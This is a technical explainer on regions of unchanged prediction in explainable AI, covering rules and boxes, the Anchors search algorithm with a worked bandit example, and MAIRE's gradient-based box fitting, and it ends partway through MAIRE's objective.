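# Regions of Unchanged Prediction: Boxes and Rules That Explain a Black-Box Model's Decision

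## What is a region of unchanged prediction?

A region of unchanged prediction is a set of inputs around one input, to all of which a machine-learning model gives the same answer. Finding such regions is a branch of explainable AI, which aims to make the outputs of complex models understandable to the people who build them, audit them or are affected by their decisions. When a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the region gives the range over which the applicant's age, savings or requested sum could have varied without changing the refusal.

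The instance is the input whose prediction needs explaining. The methods treat the model as a black box, which means they can send it an input and read its output, but do not use its code or its training. Each input sent is a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of how much work an explanation takes. Because the methods need only inputs and outputs, the same method works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a scoring service that one company rents from another. However, everything known about the region comes from a finite number of queries.

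### Rules and boxes

The set of all inputs that share the instance's prediction can have almost any shape, including holes and separate pieces, and with nine or thirty features nobody could picture it. Researchers therefore fit a simpler shape to it. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) uses a polytope, a shape with flat faces that may slant. Slanted faces can follow a slanted boundary, but each one combines several features in a single condition, which makes the polytope hard to describe in words. Most other work uses conditions on one feature at a time, written as a rule or a box.

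A rule is a conjunction of conditions that the instance meets, and features outside the rule may take any value. The best-known version comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. One of their models classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and for the sentence "This movie is not bad" the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" both appear. Replacing the other words almost never changes the model's positive prediction. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one of their rules predicts a good loan when the credit score is between 649 and 699 and the loan amount is between $5,400 and $10,000.

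A box has one interval for every numeric feature and one set of allowed values for every categorical feature. *MAIRE* (Sharma, Reddy and colleagues, 2020) represents it as two lists of numbers, the lower bounds and the upper bounds, with the instance between them. A rule made of ranges is also a box, in which each feature the rule doesn't mention has its full range. The difference is mostly in how easy they are to read. A rule with two conditions stays short even in a dataset with forty columns, whereas a box has forty entries, many of which may restrict their feature.

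### Precision, size and the general problem

Write f for the black box, x for the instance and B for the region. Precision is the share of inputs in B that keep the instance's prediction:

precision(B) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z lies in B )

Here z is an input drawn at random from a reference distribution. Papers differ on whether this distribution should be the data, perturbed copies of the instance, or uniform samples. Coverage is the probability that z falls in B.

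Coverage measures a box's size by where inputs lie, whereas volume is the product of the box's side lengths. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, rank boxes by volume. They call precision "purity" and measure it over points drawn uniformly from the box. Their boxes mark where a simpler model stays close to the black box, but the definitions also apply to unchanged predictions. Switching a feature from euros to cents multiplies every box's volume by 100, so the ranking does not depend on units. Ranking by volume requires limits on every feature, because otherwise a box could rank first by stretching to infinity along a feature that the model ignores. Havasi and colleagues therefore limit each feature to its range in the data.

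When a model outputs a number, the user has to decide what counts as "the same prediction", because almost any change to the input moves the output a little. Lemhadri and colleagues ask the user for a range of outputs that count as unchanged, called the closeness interval. If the prediction is 13 and the user regards anything from 10 to 20 as practically the same, the interval extends 3 below the prediction and 7 above it. For a medical measurement, the interval might be the accepted healthy range. The definition of precision then stays the same, except that "f(z) lies in the interval" replaces "f(z) = f(x)". A wider interval permits a larger region, so a region for a numeric prediction is hard to interpret without knowing the interval.

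With these pieces the general problem fits on one line:

maximise size(B), subject to precision(B) ≥ τ and x in B

The user chooses the threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues maximise coverage and use a threshold of 0.95 in their examples, while Sharma and colleagues maximise the fraction of data points in the box, subject to the user's threshold. Without a threshold, the largest region would be the whole input space. The region must also contain the applicant, because otherwise the search could return a large block of inputs far from her, which would describe the model accurately but not explain her case.

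A box with precision 1 is homogeneous. In *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) aim only for homogeneous boxes. They call such a box maximal if extending it along any single feature would lower its precision below 1. The largest homogeneous box is always maximal, but a maximal box can be much smaller than the largest one, even in a very small example.

### A model with two inputs

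Let x1 be the amount a person asks to borrow and x2 the person's existing debt, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The black box approves the loan whenever x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The instance is (0.2, 0.3), which sums to 0.5, so the black box approves it. Assume every point of the unit square is equally likely, so that a region's coverage equals its volume (here, area). The approved inputs fill the triangle below the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, which has area 0.5.

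In any box the riskiest input is the top right corner, where the requested sum and the existing debt are both at their highest. If the model approves that corner, it approves everything else in the box. A box with upper edges u1 and u2 is therefore homogeneous exactly when u1 + u2 ≤ 1. The lower edges can drop to 0 without adding any refused inputs. Every maximal box therefore has the form [0, u] × [0, 1−u], because raising either upper edge would include refused inputs. The box has to contain the instance, which requires u ≥ 0.2 and 1−u ≥ 0.3, so u can take any value from 0.2 to 0.7.

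So this model, about as simple as a model with two inputs can be, has infinitely many maximal boxes for a single applicant. Their areas are u(1−u):

| u | Box | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.8] | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | [0, 0.7] × [0, 0.3] | 0.21 |

The largest box is the square with side 0.5, which covers half of the approved triangle. A search that stops when no edge can move further might return the box with u = 0.2, and checking that box's edges would not show that a larger one exists.

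The boxes also give very different explanations. With u = 0.2, the applicant could have carried debt of up to 0.8 but could not have asked for any more money. With u = 0.7, she could have asked for up to 0.7 but could not have carried any more debt. Both explanations are correct, and maximising area is only a convention for choosing between them.

A rule that constrains only one feature has lower precision here. Among single conditions that the instance satisfies, x1 ≤ 0.2 has the highest precision, 0.90. The best condition on x2 alone, x2 ≤ 0.3, reaches 0.85. A rule must therefore constrain both features to meet a precision threshold of 0.95.

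### What a precision of 95% buys

Suppose the user accepts 95% precision. By symmetry, the best box is a square, [0, s] × [0, s]. When s exceeds 0.5, a corner of the square extends past the diagonal. This corner is a triangle with legs of length 2s − 1, so its area is (2s − 1)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.05s², or 5% of the square's area, gives 2s − 1 = s√0.1, so s = 1/(2 − √0.1) ≈ 0.594. The square's area is then about 0.353.

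Allowing one input in twenty to be refused enlarged the region by 41%, which is why many methods allow some impurity. The refused inputs are all in the box's top right corner. Someone at (0.55, 0.55) meets both conditions of the rule "x1 and x2 at most 0.594" but is refused, as is everyone near that point. The 95% is an average over the whole box and doesn't apply to any individual input.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this worry. In the paper, an explanation is informative if, for some random sample of inputs, it rules out a pattern of predictions that the instance's own prediction had left open. For decision trees of unlimited depth, a rule with precision exactly 1 is always informative, but a rule with precision strictly between 0 and 1 never is, however close to 1 it comes. The proof uses the fact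 that such a tree can place a tiny cell around each point in any finite sample and assign it either answer. These cells hold almost no probability, so the tree can still be arranged elsewhere to give the rule the stated precision.

The result applies to readers who assume nothing about how complicated the model is, and few readers are like that. Günther and colleagues also prove that rules of any precision become informative once the depth of the tree has a known limit. Similarly, a loan officer who expects the model to treat similar applicants in much the same way learns something from a 95% box. But that conclusion depends on the officer's expectation and fails if the model's decisions vary more among similar applicants, whereas a homogeneous box is informative without any such assumption.

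### An applicant for €4,000

Dandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a credit dataset of nine features. A 22-year-old woman who has a skilled job and rents her home applies for a €4,000 car loan. The model classifies applications as low, moderate or high risk and rates hers moderate, so the bank rejects it. The closeness interval covers every predicted probability of default that counts as moderate risk, for instance 30% to 60%. The table shows the feature values that keep her at moderate risk, first when only one feature changes, then when all nine may change together.

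| Feature | Applicant | Changed alone | Changed together | Range in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | either | either | female, male |
| Savings | little | any | any | little to rich |
| Purpose | car | any | any | car, radio/TV, furniture, others |
| Age | 22 | 19–75 | 19–22 | 19–75 |
| Job | skilled | any | skilled or highly skilled | unskilled to highly skilled |
| Housing | rent | any | rent only | own, free, rent |
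| Checking account | moderate | little or moderate | little or moderate | little to rich |
| Amount (€) | 4,000 | 2,127–8,424 | 4,000–5,389 | 276–18,424 |
| Duration (months) | 30 | 6–44 | 26–33 | 6–72 |

If only her age changed, she could be anywhere from 19 to 75 and the model would still predict moderate risk. If her other features may also vary within the box, that range shrinks to 19 to 22. Job and housing can likewise take any value when varied alone, but are restricted when the other features vary too. An analyst who varied one feature at a time would have concluded that none of the three affected her prediction.

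Lemhadri and colleagues give a starker example of the same effect. The model's output is x1 times x2, and the instance is (0, 0). Changing either feature alone always leaves the output at 0, so both seem irrelevant when tested separately, but changing both to 1 raises the output to 1. In the two-input loan model, the single-feature ranges are 0 to 0.7 for the requested sum and 0 to 0.8 for the debt. A box formed from these ranges has a precision of only 78%.

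The joint box's interval for the amount begins at €4,000, exactly what she asked for, but with her other values unchanged she could have asked for as little as €2,127 without changing the outcome. An edge of a maximal box marks the point beyond which the prediction would change for *some* combination of the other values in the box, and that combination may be very different from the applicant's. The interval of 19 to 22 for age is also not the only truthful one. As with the loan model, which has many maximal boxes, another box might allow a wider range of ages but a narrower range of amounts.

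Dandl and colleagues also propose using such boxes to audit models. A box that left out male customers would be a reason to check whether the model treats the sexes differently. But they warn that a box containing both sexes is no evidence that the model is fair, because it covers only one neighbourhood of one applicant.

### Feature weights

Feature attribution is the more common way to explain a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe its output as a vector that divides the credit or blame for a prediction among the input features, with one number for each. The two kinds of explanation give different information, as the loan model shows. Suppose the model approves an applicant when the score 1 − x1 − x2 is 0 or above. The slope of the score is −1 in each feature everywhere, so if slopes are used as weights, applicants at (0.2, 0.3)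 and (0.49, 0.50) receive identical weights, even though the second is much closer to being refused.

Sharma and colleagues object that ranking features by importance does not show that values within a certain range lead to one class and values outside it to another. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that feature weights also don't show which inputs they apply to. In their sentiment example, the explanation of one review gives "not" a positive weight, and a user who assumes the same for a different review is wrong. A rule that requires both "not" and "bad" shows that it applies only to reviews containing both words.

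Boxes carry some information about which features matter. Dandl and colleagues prove that a feature the model never uses keeps its full range in a maximal box, and that a feature that could change the prediction by itself never keeps its full range in a homogeneous box. They therefore read the full ranges for savings and purpose in the credit example as a sign that neither has a local effect. But a narrower interval does not necessarily mean a more important feature. The loan model treats its two inputs identically, yet the box with u = 0.2 allows one of them a range four times as wide as the other.

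### "If only" and "even if"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. They look for the "closest possible world" with the other outcome, the one that requires the smallest change, but allow that several diverse counterfactuals may be more useful than the closest one. For the applicant at (0.2, 0.3), the nearest refusals lie just past (0.45, 0.55).

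A semifactual is the "even if" counterpart of a counterfactual: a changed input that would still receive the same prediction. According to Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, a good counterfactual is usually the smallest change that alters the outcome, whereas a good semifactual is often the largest change that does not. In their invented example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets the $20,000 loan he asked for. He would still have got the loan if he had asked for $65,000 (a semifactual), but not if he had asked for $70,000 (a counterfactual). The tipping point for the loan amount therefore lies between those two figures.

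Semifactuals have no universally accepted formal definition, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026). Some researchers look for the largest change that leaves the outcome the same, others prefer to change few features, and others look for the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the outcome, whatever values the other features take.

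Every point in a homogeneous box is a semifactual, so the box provides many "even if" statements. In the example from Dandl and colleagues, the 22-year-old would still have been rated a moderate risk even with a moderate savings balance and a highly skilled job. Some of these statements describe changes for the worse and show a safety margin. Even with little in her checking account, she would have been rated a moderate risk rather than a high one.

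A single semifactual is a much weaker claim than a box. In the loan model, the approved input farthest from (0.2, 0.3) is (1, 0), the maximum loan with no debt. No homogeneous box contains both points, because it would also have to contain (1, 0.3), which the model refuses. The statement "Even if you had asked for the maximum and had no debts, you would still have been approved" is true and perhaps striking, but it covers only that one input, not the combinations of loan and debt in between.

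The two forms also affect people differently. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, review experiments by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne that used stories such as one about Philip, who has an allergic reaction after choosing an ice-cream sundae. People judged his choice to be more of a cause when told that he would have been fine if only he had chosen something else, and less of a cause when told that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split. These results suggest that semifactuals incline people to accept that the outcome would have happened anyway, which may benefit a bank more than the applicant it has turned down.

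An applicant who wants a different decision needs a counterfactual, because a region gives her only part of the information she needs. Dandl and colleagues describe a person whom a model expects to develop diabetes. If every realistic amount of exercise lies inside the box, more exercise alone will not change the prediction. A change of diet that lies outside the box might change it, but leaving the box does not guarantee a different prediction. For example, the point (0.6, 0.3) is outside the largest box for the loan model, but the model still approves it.

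## How does the Anchors algorithm search for a rule?

We can work out the regions of the two-input loan model on paper because we know its formula, but we can only query a real black box. Anchors, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, starts from a rule with no conditions and adds conditions until the prediction almost never changes among inputs that meet them.

### From the shortest rule to the widest

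Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) first presented the method, under the name aLIME, in the workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters*. They looked for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 95%. They used length as a proxy for the effort of reading a rule, and noted that longer rules also cover fewer cases. In one example from the Adult dataset, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one low earner, the whole rule is that the person's education stopped at high school or earlier.

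Length is only a rough guide to size, since one single-condition rule may apply to half the population and another to one person in a hundred. The 2018 paper therefore maximises coverage directly:

maximise coverage(A), subject to P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here A is a rule that the instance satisfies. The general problem in the previous section required the precision itself to reach τ, but nobody can compute a rule's exact precision for an arbitrary black box. The search estimates it from random inputs, and an unlucky sample can make a poor rule look good. The probability in the constraint accounts for this sampling error. With δ = 0.05, the search should be 95% confident that the rule's true precision is at least τ.

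The default Anchors implementation for text still uses the 2016 objective. According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, it minimises the number of words in the rule because coverage takes a lot of computation and there is often no collection of texts to measure it on.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

The candidate conditions are the instance's own feature values, one for each feature. For the 22-year-old car buyer, they include "housing is rent" and "job is skilled". Any subset of these conditions is a possible rule, so her nine features give 512 rules, and forty features would give more than a trillion. The search can test only a tiny fraction of them.

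The search begins with the empty rule, which applies to every input. If the model gives nearly all inputs the same answer, the empty rule is already precise enough, and its coverage is 1. This is typical of very imbalanced datasets, according to the documentation of Alibi, an open-source Python library with a widely used version of Anchors built on the first author's code. Otherwise, the search forms one candidate rule per condition and estimates each rule's precision by drawing random inputs that meet the rule, querying the black box on them, and counting how many get the same prediction as the instance. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues create each random input by holding the rule's features fixed and taking all the other values from one row of the dataset.

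In the simplest version, the search keeps the most precise candidate, tries adding each remaining condition to it, and repeats until a rule passes the threshold. Each added condition lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, and usually raises precision. A rule that fixes every feature to the instance's exact value has a precision of 1.

### Which candidate deserves the next query?

Giving every candidate the same number of queries would waste most queries on clearly bad rules. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice among candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is a machine, or arm. A pull queries the model on a random input that meets the rule, and returns 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise. The search only needs to find the best arm, so a pull that returns 0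 is no worse than one that returns 1.

Anchors uses KL-LUCB, a method from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate rule's precision. At each step it samples the candidate with the highest average precision so far and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. It then chooses the first, whose precision is within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ.

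The letters KL stand for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a share p of n samples kept the prediction, the lower bound is the smallest q that satisfies

n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β

and the upper bound is the largest such q. The number β is larger when the user demands more confidence.

The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, which depend on the number of samples but not on how close the average is to 1. The difference is large for the high-precision rules that Anchors searches for. If β = 4.6 and every sample keeps the prediction, a Hoeffding bound of the form p − √(β/2n) reaches 0.95 after about 920 samples, while the KL bound reaches it after 90.

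### Accepting rules and keeping several alive

The best candidate may still fall short of the threshold τ, so the search compares the candidate's bounds with τ. It accepts the rule as an anchor if the lower bound is above τ and rejects it if the upper bound is below τ. If τ lies between the bounds, the search draws more samples until one bound crosses τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues see two flaws in the simplest version. It follows a single rule, so it can never undo a poor early choice. It also stops at the first short anchor it finds, even if another anchor has higher coverage. Their final algorithm is a beam search, which keeps the B most precise rules from each round for the next. It returns the anchor with the highest coverage of all those it finds.

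The search also uses coverage to discard candidates without querying the black box, since checking whether an input meets a rule doesn't require a prediction. Adding conditions to a rule can never raise its coverage, so once the search has found an anchor that covers 18% of inputs, it can drop every candidate that covers 18% or less, along with all extensions of those candidates. The search ends when no candidates remain.

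The published settings differ from the defaults in Alibi:

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi default |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Allowed error probability δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance ε when comparing rules | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Beam width B | 10 | 1 |

Alibi's default beam width is 1, so the search follows a single rule and has the flaws that beam search was meant to fix. Ribeiro and colleagues called their own parameter values reasonable and left the study of how much those values matter to future work.

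### A small search by hand

Suppose a model approves an applicant who meets four candidate conditions: she has high savings, wants a small amount, wants a short term, and owns her home. Let τ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and B = 2. The counts and coverages below are invented. The bounds use β = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which is the acceptance-test value for a search of this size in the source code from Seldon, the company behind Alibi. That code uses a stricter β to compare candidates, but this example uses the same value throughout.

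The search first draws 100 samples for each condition. The prediction remains approval in 92 samples for high savings, 84 for a short term, 76 for a small amount and 60 for home ownership. The search will carry two rules forward, but second place is still uncertain. The short term has a lower bound of 0.710 and the small amount has an upper bound of 0.872, so the gap is 0.162, which is more than the tolerance. The search therefore draws 100 more samples for each of these two rules. The prediction is now approval in 170 of 200 samples for the short term and 150 of 200 for the small amount. The gap has shrunk to 0.071, which is within the tolerance, so the search carries high savings and the short term forward.

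The second round has five pairs, because each of the two surviving rules can be combined with any other condition and one pair comes up twice. After 100 samples each, the two best pairs are high savings with a short term, and high savings with a small amount. The table shows the acceptance test's results for the surviving rules of both rounds.

| Rule | Approvals | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
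|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | 170 of 200 | 0.763 | 0.916 | reject |
| High savings | 92 of 100 | 0.813 | 0.978 | sample further |
| High savings, after more samples | 455 of 500 | 0.866 | 0.944 | reject |
| High savings and short term | 100 of 100 | 0.955 | 1.000 | accept |
| High savings and small amount | 98 of 100 | 0.906 | 0.999 | sample further |
| High savings and small amount, after more samples | 490 of 500 | 0.955 | 0.994 | accept |

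A rejected rule isn't lost. It fails as an answer but stays in the beam, and the next round builds on it.

Both accepted pairs meet the constraint. Suppose the pair with the short term covers 12% of inputs and the pair with the small amount covers 18%. The search selects the second, although its estimated precision is lower. Any three-condition rule built from either pair covers at most 18%, so the search prunes them all and ends after 1,900 queries.

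With a beam of 1, the search would have kept only high savings, added the short term as the most precise extension, and stopped at a rule that covers 12% of inputs. A beam of 2 can also miss the best rule. Suppose that a short term, a small amount and home ownership together have a precision of 97% and cover 20% of inputs. If no pair of these conditions is among the two most precise pairs, the search never tries all three together. A beam of 6 would have kept all six possible pairs and found this rule.

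The number of queries also depends on how close a rule's precision is to the threshold. In this example, a rule passes after 90 queries if every sample keeps the prediction, but needs about 4,000 if only 96% do. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when two candidates are nearly tied, and suggest widening the tolerance or capping the number of samples.

The code from Seldon avoids many of these queries by using a looser test. It accepts a rule when the average is at least τ and the lower bound exceeds τ − 0.05. It would have accepted high savings with a small amount after the first 100 samples, since 0.98 is above 0.95 and 0.906 is above 0.90. When the average is below τ, the code draws more samples only if the upper bound reaches τ + 0.05. With τ = 0.95 that means an upper bound of 1, so it would have rejected high savings at 92 of 100. In this example, the looser test saves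 800 of the 1,900 queries. However, it gives confidence only that an accepted rule has a precision of about 90%, although the user asked for 95%.

### Why numeric features need bins

Anchors needs numeric features cut into bins before the search starts, because a condition such as "the amount is exactly €4,000", unlike "housing is rent", applies to almost nobody. Alibi's documentation describes cutting each feature at quantiles of the training data, for example into four or ten bins with equal numbers of examples, and requiring the feature to stay in the bin that contains the instance's value.

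In the two-input loan model, the rule depends heavily on the cuts. For the applicant at (0.2, 0.3), a rule has to constrain both features to reach 95% precision, so there is only one candidate for each set of cuts.

| Cuts on each feature | Applicant's bins | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0–0.7 and 0–0.7 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0–0.5 and 0–0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0–0.25 and 0.25–0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 |
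| every 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 and 0.2–0.3 | 1 | 0.01 |

The best possible box at 95% precision covers 35.3% of applicants. A single cut at 0.5 happens to be well placed and gives a rule that covers 25%. Quartiles reduce coverage to 6.25%, and ten bins reduce it to 1%. A single cut at 0.7 gives no valid anchor, because the bins are too coarse to exclude enough refused applicants.

That last case undermines a guarantee in the 2018 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the search always succeeds eventually, because a rule that matches the instance exactly is a valid anchor. After binning, the most specific rule can only require an input to fall in the same bins as the instance, and those bins may also contain inputs with other predictions. When Seldon's code finds no valid anchor, it returns the best rule it found and warns that the bins may be too wide and that using more of them may help.

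More bins help most if a rule can span several of them. If the search can also use one-sided conditions, such as "debt is at most 0.5", quartile cuts recover the square with coverage 0.25. Cuts at every tenth allow a box of 0.6 by 0.5, with coverage 0.30 and 98% precision. The box's edges still have to lie on the cuts, and a single cut at 0.7 still yields no anchor. In a textbook chapter on the method, Goerke and Lang warn that careless binning can blur the model's decision boundaries. They add that no single way of binning is best, so users need to know their data before choosing one.

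Other methods avoid bins. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) mentions the Minimal Sufficient Rules of Amoukou and Brunel, which resemble anchors for tabular data but work directly on continuous features and also apply to models with numeric outputs.

### Nine conditions for one prediction

Even with good bins, some instances have no short anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues show one from the Adult dataset, a married man with a blue-collar job for whom the model gives a probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record flips the prediction. His anchor has nine conditions out of a possible twelve:

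- he lives in the United States, is white and is male
- he is married, and his relationship status is "husband"
- he is over 28 and at most 37, and finished his education at high school
- he has a blue-collar occupation and a low capital loss

For another person in the same dataset, having no capital gain or loss and never having married is enough for the model to predict low income.

The long rule is correct, but it applies to few other people, and a reader learns little from it except that the case was close. Part of it is also redundant, since "husband" already implies "married". Ribeiro and colleagues concede that feature weights may be more useful here because they give some idea of which features push the prediction each way, although a reader may still apply them to the wrong people.

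However, a narrow margin doesn't always produce a narrow rule. In the loan model, the applicant at (0.49, 0.50) is very close to refusal, which leaves the search fewer boxes to choose from. But one of them, the square from 0 to 0.5 on both features, is the largest homogeneous box in the model. The man in the Adult dataset has twelve features, and small changes in many of them can alter the prediction, so the rule has to fix most of them.

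### When two anchors disagree

Each anchor explains one instance, and the search doesn't compare it with the anchors of other instances. Two anchors with opposite predictions can therefore apply to the same input. In the loan model, "both values are at most 0.594" predicts approval with a precision of 95%. By symmetry, "both values are at least 0.406" predicts refusal with the same precision. Someone at (0.55, 0.50) meets both rules. The model refuses her, so the first rule's prediction is wrong.

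Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts possible but unlikely, partly because of the precision guarantee. The guarantee limits conflicts because the model gives every input only one prediction, so any input that meets both rules must be an exception to at least one of them. If both rules have a precision of at least τ under the same reference distribution, the probability that an input meets both is at most (1 − τ) times the sum of the two coverages. For the two loan rules, that limit is 0.05 × (0.353 + 0.353), or about 3.5% of applicants, and the actual overlap equals this limit. Homogeneous boxes with opposite predictions can overlap only in a set of inputs with probability zero.

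The other reason they give is that users would see a selected set of anchors. Their selection procedure picks a few anchors that together cover as many instances as possible, which favours rules with little overlap. A bank that explains every decision to the person concerned cannot select anchors this way. With 1,000 anchors there are almost 500,000 pairs, so even a small chance of conflict in each pair can produce many conflicts.

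Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call this problem negative overlap. They use a logic solver to check whether any possible input could meet the conditions of both rules, after ruling out impossible combinations such as an unemployed person with a high salary. In their experiments, Anchors did not prevent negative overlap. Their check counts a conflict even if only extremely rare inputs reveal it, so the finding is compatible with the claim that a user will seldom meet one. But such conflicts matter in high-risk settings, where an applicant could point to a rule under which she should have been approved. Ribeiro and colleagues propose alerting the user to the conflict and suggesting a higher precision threshold, which reduces the possible overlap but makes the rules longer.

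### Reusing the work of earlier searches

The number of queries grows quickly with the number of features. With twelve features and a beam of 10, each of the ten rules entering the third round can be extended with any of ten remaining conditions, which gives up to 100 candidates to compare. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a single explanation can take several hours in some settings. When the black box is a language model billed per call, the queries also cost money.

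Their remedy is to store an intermediate rule from each search, taken when its precision reaches 0.8, because a finished anchor is usually too specific to fit another instance. For a new instance, the method looks for a similar one in memory. If it finds none, it runs the ordinary search and stores the intermediate rule.

If it finds one, it adapts the stored rule in two steps. It first replaces each condition with the closest match in the new instance. For example, the stored rule for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" might be that the word "best" appears. The new sentence, "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", lacks that word, so "nice" replaces it. The algorithm then continues the usual search from the adapted rule until the precision reaches 0.95. Most of the reduction in computation comes from skipping the early rounds.

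Yu and colleagues measured the average time per explanation on three tasks:

| Task | Black box | Anchors (s) | MAnchors (s) | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income | neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income | boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Sentiment | random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
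| Sentiment | Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
| Images | YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

MAnchors cuts the most time where Anchors is slowest. Explaining one prediction of Llama 3, a language model, took more than eight minutes with Anchors and about one with MAnchors. For the two fastest tabular models, MAnchors is faster by a tenth of a second or less, which few users would notice. It also needs a stock of earlier explanations, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a single decision. In these tests, building that stock took up to 100 inputs per category.

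The rules get slightly worse. On the Llama task, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose from 4.34 conditions to 5.39. With Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the speed-up was 4.56× on one sentiment dataset, but coverage fell by almost a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to stored instances that aren't similar enough to the new one. The adapted rule then starts with unhelpful conditions, and the search has to add others to compensate.

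They also set δ to 0.6 and describe this as the default for Anchors, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under the formula in both papers, δ = 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the precision threshold. Both methods ran with the same setting, so the comparison is fair. But at δ = 0.05 both would need more samples, and the speed-ups might differ.

Other recent work changes the search itself. *MiSS* (2026) looks for minimal sets of features that suffice for a prediction. Compared with Anchors and other rule methods on ten tabular datasets, it showed a trade-off between quality and running time that varied by dataset. *ReasonX* (2026) is 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, and its rules had higher average precision and coverage but were longer. It is faster because it reads rules off a decision tree fitted to imitate the black box, whereas Anchors queries the black box again for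 every instance.

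## Can gradient ascent set the edges of a box?

Anchors can place the edge of a numeric condition only at the boundary of a predefined bin. MAIRE, the method by Sharma and colleagues, needs no bins. It scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and lets the box's lower and upper edges take any value in that range. With D features, the box has 2D edges, and gradient ascent adjusts them all together. At each step, it calculates which small change to the edges would raise a score fastest and makes that change.

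The gradient measures how the score changes as the edges move, so the method doesn't need access to the black box's internals. It queries the model once for each input in a sample, such as the training data, and can then move the edges thousands of times without another query.

### Replacing a step with a slope

Coverage and precision on a sample are based on counts, so their slope with respect to the box's edges is zero almost everywhere, and gradient ascent has no direction to follow. Suppose there is one feature, the box runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and a sample point lies at 0.65. Moving the upper edge to 0.61 or 0.64 leaves the count unchanged, and moving it to 0.65 raises the count by one.

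Sharma and colleagues replace each yes-or-no test with a function that keeps the jump but slopes gently on both sides of it:

Γ(t) = c1 × σ(c2 × t) + (1 − c1) × step(t)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and step(t) is 0 for negative t, 1 for positive t and 0.5 at zero. The experiments use c1 = 0.4 and c2 = 15. With these values, Γ rises from 0 to 0.2 as t approaches zero, jumps to 0.8, and then rises toward 1.

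An input is inside the box if it passes 2D comparisons, one with each edge. The method scores every comparison with Γ, averages the scores, subtracts a constant c_h (0.8 in the experiments) and applies Γ again:

h(z) = Γ( average of the 2D scores − c_h )

The result, h, should be close to 1 for inputs inside the box and close to 0 for those outside. Approximate coverage is the average of h over the sample. Approximate precision is the sum of h over the inputs that share the instance's prediction, divided by the sum of h over all inputs.

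For the sample point at 0.65, the formulas give these values as the upper edge moves:

| Upper edge | Inside the box? | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | no | 0.013 |
| 0.62 | no | 0.016 |
| 0.64 | no | 0.93 |
| 0.65 | yes | 0.94 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.96 |

The point counts as inside slightly early, when the edge reaches 0.64, because the formula gives upper edges a tolerance of 0.02. Every outward move now raises h a little, so the gradient points outwards. But the jump when the point enters the box adds nothing to the gradient. The gradient therefore shows which way to move the edge while greatly understating the gain. At 0.62, for example, the slope is tiny, although the point is about to add more than 0.9.

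### The full objective

Sharma and colleagues combine the box's size, the precision threshold τ and the need to contain the instance in one score:

maximise approximate coverage
+ λ1 × approximate precision × [1 + sgn(τ − exact precision)]
− λ2 × Σ [ max(0, l_j − x_j) + max(0, x_j − u_j) ]

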